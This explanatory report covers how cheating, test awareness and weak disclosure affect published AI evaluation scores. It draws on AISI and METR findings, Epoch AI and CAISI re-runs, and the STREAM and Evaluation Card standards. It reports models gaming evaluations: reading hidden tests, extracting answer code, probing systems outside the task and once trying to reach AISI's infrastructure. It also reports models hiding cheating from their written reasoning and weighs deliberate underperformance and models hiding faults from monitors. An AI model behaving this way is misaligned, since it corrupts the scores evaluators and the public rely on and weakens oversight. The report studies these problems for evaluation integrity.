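The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within a set scope and following rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and labelled any action that went outside the scope or broke a rule. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower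 bounds.

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This rate counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many of the model's successes were fake. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

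Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, and probed the evaluation software for answers. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

It is unclear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that training methods have a large effect. But CAISI describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. The experiment covered five models from two companies, which is too few to settle the question, and a model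 may behave differently when no honest solution exists.

### METR's time horizon

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure.

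For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task length, and one way to write it is:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, P(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, since P(t) is one half when t equals H. If H is 10 hours and β is 1, the predicted success rate is 91% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 40-hour tasks.

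A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours or that it can do any ten-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human times are closest to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and that the tasks have clearer goals than most paid work. The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of task. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It also says the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models.

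### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally marks a run as a failure if the model tried to cheat. When METR (2026) tested Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. Sol had, for example, obtained information about a task's hidden tests and, in another task, extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the horizon under three rules:

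| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take more than two and a half years. It would take less time if the trend has accelerated since 2024, which METR thought possible.

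METR didn't accept any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes overestimates it if it couldn't. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most useful for estimating the horizon, and could also bias the result if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it found hard.

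The two higher estimates, 71 and 270 hours, are also far beyond what the tasks can measure. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) notes that none of its roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so both estimates depend on extending the curve past the longest task. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

METR turned to other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than a direct measurement would have been. OpenAI supplied the scores and had to approve METR's post, and a long-term trend can't reliably show whether a particular model has departed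 from it.

METR had a more usable estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and used this to support a judgement that the model was a low-risk improvement. By September 2026, METR was basing its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and adding a few tests of its own (METR, 2026).

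The treatment of cheating also affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that METR's estimate for the model was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. The article is AI-generated, so its figures warrant some caution. If they are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

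### What cheating means for a published score

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, cheats its way through 15 and fails the other 25. Its developer could report any of three scores:

- 75%, if cheating counts as success
- 60%, if cheating counts as failure
- 71%, if the developer leaves out the 15 tasks (60 out of 85)

A reader who sees only the 75% score can't tell how much of it reflects skill. A rival model that scored 70% without cheating would look worse, even though it solved ten more tasks. To judge the score, the reader needs the transcripts, or at least the developer's rule for what counts as cheating and the number of runs it affected. A statement that the developer "checked for cheating" is less useful because it doesn't give the score before and after the check.

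The most cautious way to count cheating depends on the claim. If a company says that its model *can* do the tasks, cheating should count as failure, because only the 60 honest solutions support the claim. If the company says that the model *cannot* reach some dangerous level, counting the 15 tasks where it cheated as successes is safer, because the model might have solved some of them honestly if it had tried. If a claim holds under both rules, the choice between them doesn't matter. Sol's time horizon couldn't support METR's conclusion under both rules, so METR needed the other evidence.

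Cheating can also be evidence of a different ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That may be a fair estimate of Sol's performance without cheating, but a model that gets hold of hidden test code has shown some skill at breaking into software. An evaluator worried about hacking shouldn't just mark such a run as a failure.

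### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model could also score below its ability by recognising that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. This threatens claims that a model cannot do something, since better tools and more attempts may not raise the score if the model is holding back. It doesn't threaten claims that a model can do something in the same way, because a model can't pass a fair test by deliberately doing badly.

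There is good evidence that models recognise tests. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being tested or trained, in both evaluations and training. But a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily trying to fail it. METR did not report that Sol had underperformed on purpose, and the cheating METR found would have raised Sol's score.

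METR was somewhat reassured by how visible Sol's misbehaviour was. It argued that if OpenAI could detect and report this behaviour, the company would probably detect more serious problems too, partly because it avoids training the model on what its private reasoning should look like. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to hide them.

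AISI's results weaken the first part of this argument. The models in its study often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. If testers can miss cheating in the reasoning, they could also miss deliberate underperformance, which leaves less evidence elsewhere in the transcript because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like a mistake.

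### Reading transcripts, changing the scoring and repairing tasks

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, and reading a small sample will miss rare behaviour, so most evaluators use both AI and human reviewers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and refining the criteria as people check the results. CAISI's AI reviewers became much more reliable when it gave them the intended solution to each task. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewer models, since any one of them makes occasional mistakes.

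METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide how to score them. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a careful independent result may not be ready on launch day.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that reading a model's reasoning is especially important because it often reveals the model's intentions before it acts. AISI's findings suggest that reviewers should check the actions just as carefully. Evaluators now share some of their methods. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint guide from AISI, METR and others, demonstrates log analysis with the free tool Inspect Scout. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the US centre's contribution.

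Publishing transcripts lets outsiders look for problems that the tester missed. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that models could find future versions of the code in a project's history. They could check how this had affected past leaderboard results because the benchmark's public repository held the transcripts. CAISI learned from other testers' transcripts that they ran the same benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. For private tests, an evaluator could publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks.

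Once reviewers have found the cheating, the evaluator can calculate the score under more than one rule, as METR did. This takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between the results is a reason not to rely on any of them.

Repairing the tasks is even better, because the model must then either solve them legitimately or fail. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. Evaluators can also restore the original test files before grading. This was done on SWE-bench Verified, so the models that edited its tests gained nothing. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so fixing those tasks could remove most of the cheating.

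Some of the fixes change the instructions. CAISI had never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online. Its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict, banning models from looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. CAISI now allows downloading the source code and states that a model must use the intended vulnerability to pass.

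Strict test limits, such as blocking internet access, can make a model look weaker than it is, since people using it for real work will often give it that access. A test without internet access may be fairer for comparing two models but wrong for showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. Closing a loophole also changes the test, so the evaluator needs to rerun older models before comparing their scores with those of new models.

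## What happened when outsiders repeated the tests

The checks so far were mostly about what a published score means, taking the score as given, whereas re-running the test checks whether the score is accurate. If a developer invented a score or got it with undisclosed help, outsiders who run the same test on the same model should get a lower one. On simple question tests, outsiders have usually got almost the same score. Agent tests, which now make up much of a launch table, are harder to repeat, and there is much less evidence about them.

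### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI made the most direct comparison. It picked one model from each of eight developers, in each case the best that it had run on GPQA Diamond. It then looked up the score that the developer had published, usually in a launch paper, blog post or model documentation, and calculated:

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score)/Epoch AI's standard error

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the published score and Epoch AI's.

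| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | z | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
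| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The Mistral row doesn't bear on that conclusion, because Mistral hadn't published a GPQA Diamond score and Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. Developers reported the other seven scores themselves.

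The test could only have detected fairly large exaggerations. GPT-5's score had a standard error of 2.2 points, and at that level the test flags only differences of about 4.3 points or more. If a developer had inflated its score by 4.3 points, the test would have detected it only about half the time. The inflation would have to be about 6.2 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Based on Epoch AI's standard errors, that average has a standard error of about 1.0, so chance could easily explain it. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would fall on the same side 12.5% of the time.

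Epoch AI's standard errors are probably too wide for comparing its scores with the developers', though, because they include variation from the choice of questions, and both used the same questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of 30 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and gets the same result on the rest every time. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across runs. If each developer ran the test once and Epoch AI averaged many runs, a difference of 2.7 points would be significant for a single model, and the average difference of 1.1 points would be just over two standard errors.

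So developers' scores may really be about a point too high, which is roughly what one would expect if they tried a few prompts or settings and published the best result. That is too small to change most comparisons between models. Maverick has the largest difference, and Llama 4 did draw accusations, but 2.8 points is well short of showing that Meta invented its score.

### A larger collection with more disagreement

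Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, found much more disagreement. They combined 101,955 published results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations, and found 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a percentage scale.

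None of Epoch AI's eight comparisons would have crossed that threshold. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, though, because the 51.9% includes disagreements between outsiders, and Reuel and colleagues don't report which way the differences go. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers inflate their scores. In one of their examples, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, while the testing group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may not have tested the same one.

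Matching results from 30 organisations is difficult because they use different names for the same things. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names by hand, their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it treats two different tests as the same one, their scores will seem to diverge. The threshold also isn't adjusted for chance, so on a maths test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers (6.7 points) counts as a divergence.

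The rate is much lower when counted by model and benchmark instead of by metric. Among model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported on, results diverged for only 7.2%. The rate is probably lower because the parties often reported different metrics, which Reuel and colleagues couldn't compare.

They also found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party, so someone checking a claim usually has no second result to compare it with. That one party is often an outsider. For GPT-5, for example, 186 of the 213 results came from third parties. Results that come only from the developer are most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

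*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In eight reports, developers reran the rival models under a common setup, and in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports.

### Question tests and agent tests

There is some evidence that question tests can be trusted more than agent tests. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and Reuel and colleagues flagged only six for disagreement, although some of the others may not have had comparable metrics. For agents, the harness can change the result in ways that are hard to predict. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark. Switching harnesses substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude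 Opus and lowered that of another.

But scores on question tests can also differ widely. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, had two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. The only important difference was the software that ran the test. If Meta had published the higher score and an outsider the lower one, the gap would have looked like clear inflation.

Batzner and colleagues also tried to repeat results from HELM, a public collection of evaluations by researchers at Stanford. They ran three models on fourteen tests and compared the scores question by question. For one test, the order of the data had changed, so the same selection procedure picked different questions and they couldn't compare the results. On another, HELM's records contained blank answers from a model called Pythia, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low but non-zero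 score. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched. HELM has no product to sell, so these differences are ordinary mistakes and random variation.

Whether a repeated test gives the same result seems to depend on how completely the second tester can copy the first one's setup. A question test requires copying a prompt and a few settings, but an agent test can also require copying the tools, the memory, the time and token limits, and the computer environment. Developers rarely publish all of these, so a re-run that scores ten points lower may show only that the outsider's setup was worse.

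Cost is another obstacle. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their public database, which held over 200,000 results in May 2026, would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate excludes agent tests and running the same test multiple times, which would cost far more.

Epoch AI's study is of limited use for judging current launches. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond among its "legacy" evaluations. Six of the nine tests in its current index let the model use tools, and these six carry 70% of the weight. Nobody has published a comparison like Epoch AI's for tests that allow tool use.

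### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024. The best earlier models had solved very few of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's Mark Chen said o3 had scored over 25% using a lot of computing power.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch AI published its own results, which showed a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

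The 15-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI probably used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the standard error of the gap is about 3.7 points, and the gap is four times that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three other explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer, or the different selection of problems may have affected the score. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs and couldn't say which mattered most.

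The model had changed as well. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, who worked on o3 at OpenAI, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed, so it might not match the December demonstration. The ARC Prize Foundation also said that the released o3 was a different model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse on the foundation's reasoning tests than the December preview. A second outside tester therefore saw a drop on a different benchmark, which makes OpenAI's explanation more credible.

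OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later found, but most people remembered the 25%. That claim was probably true of the system OpenAI tested in December, but customers who expected the same score from the o3 they could buy in April would have been disappointed.

OpenAI's ties to the benchmark made people more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 main problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them.

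The Decoder reported in January 2025 that Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the withheld problems. The later re-run gives some reassurance about leaks, because OpenAI could see most of Epoch AI's 290 problems, and a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored well above 10%. The re-run is weaker evidence about the December version, which may have had different training. OpenAI should still have disclosed its access when it announced the score, because readers needed to know that it had seen the answers.

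OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, scored 32% on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's result was again different. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch AI gave much the same explanations and said it lacked "full insight into their methods".

An outsider's score can also be too low. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per FrontierMath problem because they were increasingly running out, so earlier scores may underestimate some models. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, connection errors prevented 10 of the 290 problems from finishing even after at least ten retries, and it marked them wrong. If the model had solved those problems at its usual rate, its score would have been a little over one point higher. Epoch AI disclosed both issues, but someone who saw only the headline scores wouldn't know about them.

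### Government tests of Chinese models

In 2026, the US government's CAISI checked two Chinese developers' claims against its own results. In both cases, it reproduced scores the developer had published but disagreed about how the model compared with American models.

The first model was DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results suggested that it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To make sure that it had set everything up properly, it repeated the GPQA Diamond test and got DeepSeek's published result. The disagreement appeared on other tests:

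| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Public | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Public | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% |
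| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (coding) | Private | 44% | 60% |

DeepSeek's report didn't include the last three tests, on which its model trails Opus by 14 to 17 points. DeepSeek may have reported results selectively, though it couldn't have run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Alternatively, DeepSeek's training may have prepared the model unusually well for familiar public tests. CAISI's results don't distinguish between these explanations. The hacking test is evidence against leaks explaining everything, since its questions are public and DeepSeek's model still did badly on it.

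CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But the eight-month estimate depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave equal weight to five subjects, though two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each, and DeepSeek was well behind on both. A buyer who wanted a model for science and maths would have reason to prefer DeepSeek's assessment to CAISI's. CAISI is also an American agency evaluating a Chinese competitor, so it helps that it published its settings and its check on GPQA Diamond.

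Z.ai, another Chinese company, made a bolder claim for GLM-5.2 in June. It said the model was the strongest with downloadable weights on standard coding benchmarks, and described its ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that it was probably the strongest downloadable model at coding, but did not find it close to the best Claude models. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 75.3% and 87.1%, a gap of nearly five standard errors.

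CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits. That makes it risky to compare its 75.3% score for GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's own figure. The problem is smaller when comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, because CAISI tested both, though its harness may have suited one better. Z.ai also compared the models at similar token use, a condition CAISI didn't try to reproduce exactly. CAISI's results are good evidence against the claim that GLM-5.2 is as good as Opus 4.8 at programming in general, but they don't show that any of Z.ai's published scores was false.

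CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. For other maths tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published, which asks the model for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence rating. Without the prompt, the model's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower, so a tester who didn't know about it could have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

### How common inflation appears to be

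Epoch AI and CAISI checked ten self-reported scores from eight developers, seven by Epoch AI and three by CAISI, all on question tests. None appears to be more than about three points too high, assuming CAISI's results matched as it reported. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share of badly inflated scores could be as high as 26% (at that rate, a sample of ten would include no badly inflated scores 5% of the time). The sample was also not random, because Epoch AI chose leading models from well-known companies and CAISI chose tests it could use to check its own setup.

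Large developers probably rarely invent scores on public question tests, because anyone with access to the model could expose a false score by repeating the test soon after launch, and the gain would be small. In the two best-known scandals, o3 and Llama 4, the main problem was that the company had tested a different version of the model from the one it released. Companies much more often choose favourable tests and settings, which re-running the published tests won't expose.

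A developer that inflates its scores is less likely to be caught on agent tests, because they cost more to repeat and a mismatch can have many innocent explanations. There are too few good re-runs of these tests to estimate how often developers inflate their scores.

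## What a company must disclose for its claim to be checked

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 fairly on maths because Z.ai had published its prompt. By contrast, when o3 did much worse on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's run than in OpenAI's, Epoch AI could only list possible reasons.

A disclosure is adequate if an outsider could repeat the test, or at least work out what the score means without repeating it. The contents follow from the checks that a reader would want to make:

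| Item to disclose | What a reader can't tell without it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Whether customers get the model that earned the score |
| Test questions, or samples of them | Whether the test measures the ability in the claim |
| Harness and prompts | How much the tools, memory and instructions contributed |
| Reasoning effort, and limits on time, turns or tokens | What the result cost, and whether a limit held the model back |
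| Number of attempts and how the tester combined them | Whether the model succeeds reliably or only occasionally |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and whether partial work earns credit |
| Grader, and how often it agrees with people | Whether bad answers pass or good ones fail |
| Number of questions and standard error | Whether luck could explain the lead |
| Baselines | How people and rival models do under the same conditions |
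| Contamination checks | Whether the model had already seen the questions or answers |
| Treatment of cheating | How many of the successes are real solutions |
| Results left out | Whether the company picked its best tests or runs |
| Dated log of revisions | Whether a score has changed since launch, and why |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether whoever built, funded or ran the test gains from the result |

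How much each item matters depends on the claim. Leaks and cheating are the main worries when a company says its model can do something, and weak elicitation is the main worry when it says the model can't.

Some of these items describe the benchmark, so its owner can document them once for everybody, but others describe a single run. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that a benchmark's owner can't promise that no model will find the answers during a test, since that depends on the model, the harness and the day's internet access. Only whoever ran the test can report whether the model found them.

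Official guidance lists much the same items. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series with the EU's AI Office and institutes in France and Singapore. The document recommends that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

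The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party testers, also recommends that testers who adjust their prompts or scoring between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Companies rarely publish such a record, although it would show how many prompts they tried before getting the score they reported.

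### The STREAM standard

The most detailed checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance (three criteria): what danger the test relates to, what result would indicate or rule out a worrying ability, and an example question with an answer.
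- Test construction, grading and scoring (nine): the number and type of questions, how the grading rules came about, and details of the human or AI graders.
- Elicitation (three): the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get good performance.
- Model performance (three): average or maximum scores, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions.
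- Baselines (five): who the human participants were, how they scored and how the testers motivated them, or else why there is no human comparison and what replaces it.
- Interpretation (five): the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

The last group of disclosures is unusual because it lets readers judge how much care went into the conclusion. They might learn, for example, that staff had two days to interpret the results, or that some of them disagreed with the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues say most of their approach would also apply to tests of hacking or AI research.

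The checklist has no separate item for leaked questions, cheating or later revisions, so a report could meet all 28 criteria and still leave out information that has mattered a great deal in 2026, such as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, giving full, partial or no credit for each criterion. The group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the standard didn't exist when the companies wrote their reports.

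Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. Counting each pair of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria. Of these, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of the 16 were met fully. No report met the other seven.

The figure of 16 overstates the companies' disclosure because it combines the best entry from any test in any report. Disclosure for individual tests was lower. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, fully or partly, for its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports at the time, so the average report probably disclosed less.

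The combined figure shows that the companies could have published much of the missing information, because a competitor had published it. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test but left out human scores. The other two companies gave human scores for the same test, without confidence intervals.

The seven unmet criteria include example questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers can't tell whether the questions require recalling facts or planning a difficult procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have worried about security or commercial secrets, or not thought to include these details.

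### System cards in 2026

In a broader check published in August 2026, Angulo and colleagues analysed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Two outside coders took the first capability score in the text of each document and looked for eight kinds of information about it. Using the first score measures the document's typical practice, since its best-documented test may come later.

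Of the documents, 92% included some information about elicitation, but only 13% gave a complete account, with an identifiable harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the testers combined those attempts. Two documents fully addressed whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. System cards were the least informative of the three kinds of document, which Angulo and colleagues attribute to limited space, because a card may cover dozens of tests.

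These percentages are rough because the two coders often disagreed about what counted as complete. On elicitation, they gave the same rating to only 48% of the documents they coded independently. One of the researchers then decided the disputed cases. But a different pair of coders would probably still find a large gap between how many documents mention elicitation and how many fully describe it.

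*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models in general, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added new criteria and new companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean any particular company became more secretive. The index also found that companies tend to publish evaluation results but say much less about their methods.

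The GPT-6 Astra system card, which came out after the audit, has some good features. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and explains that half of the attacks in that set came from an attacker model it hadn't used in training. It also warns readers not to compare the card's safety scores directly with those in older cards, because the tests and graders have changed.

The card's change log has six dated entries from September 2026, covering changes that include the corrected health scores and the removal of a chart that OpenAI thought confusing. Readers can see from the log that the card has changed, which was much harder with the launch post. The log would be more useful if the entry on health scores gave the old values and described the misconfiguration.

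None of these studies scores 2026 system cards against STREAM, so it is hard to say whether reporting on dangerous abilities has improved since spring 2025.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues built their database to find out what information accompanies published scores. It also showed how rarely two parties report on the same model and test. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, and designed a record called an Evaluation Card. Software fills in the card from existing sources, so nobody has to complete another form.

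Each card traces a score to a specific measurement. A claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several versions of that test. The card specifies that the score is accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It also shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other results for the same model disagree.

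To count as reproducible, a result from an ordinary question test needs only two recorded settings, the randomness of the model's answers and the maximum length of its output. Agent tests also need the harness, the plan the agent followed and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required detail. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the randomness setting from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits.

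Developers disclosed less than third parties did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, third parties had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers had filled in 0.0%.

Some developers do publish their settings, despite that zero. Z.ai published its maths prompt, and OpenAI put several settings in footnotes to the Astra launch. Reuel and colleagues collected their data from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, so their database may have missed settings published in a footnote or a long PDF. Angulo and colleagues had people read the documents and found at least a mention of elicitation in most of them. The two findings are consistent if companies describe some methods in prose but rarely provide a complete record that software can read.

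Reuel and colleagues also checked benchmarks' documentation for 28 fields, including what a benchmark measures and its known limitations. The median benchmark had about three of them (10.7%). This figure probably understates how much benchmark owners document, because the researchers had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, many fields would be empty even if the original paper contained the information.

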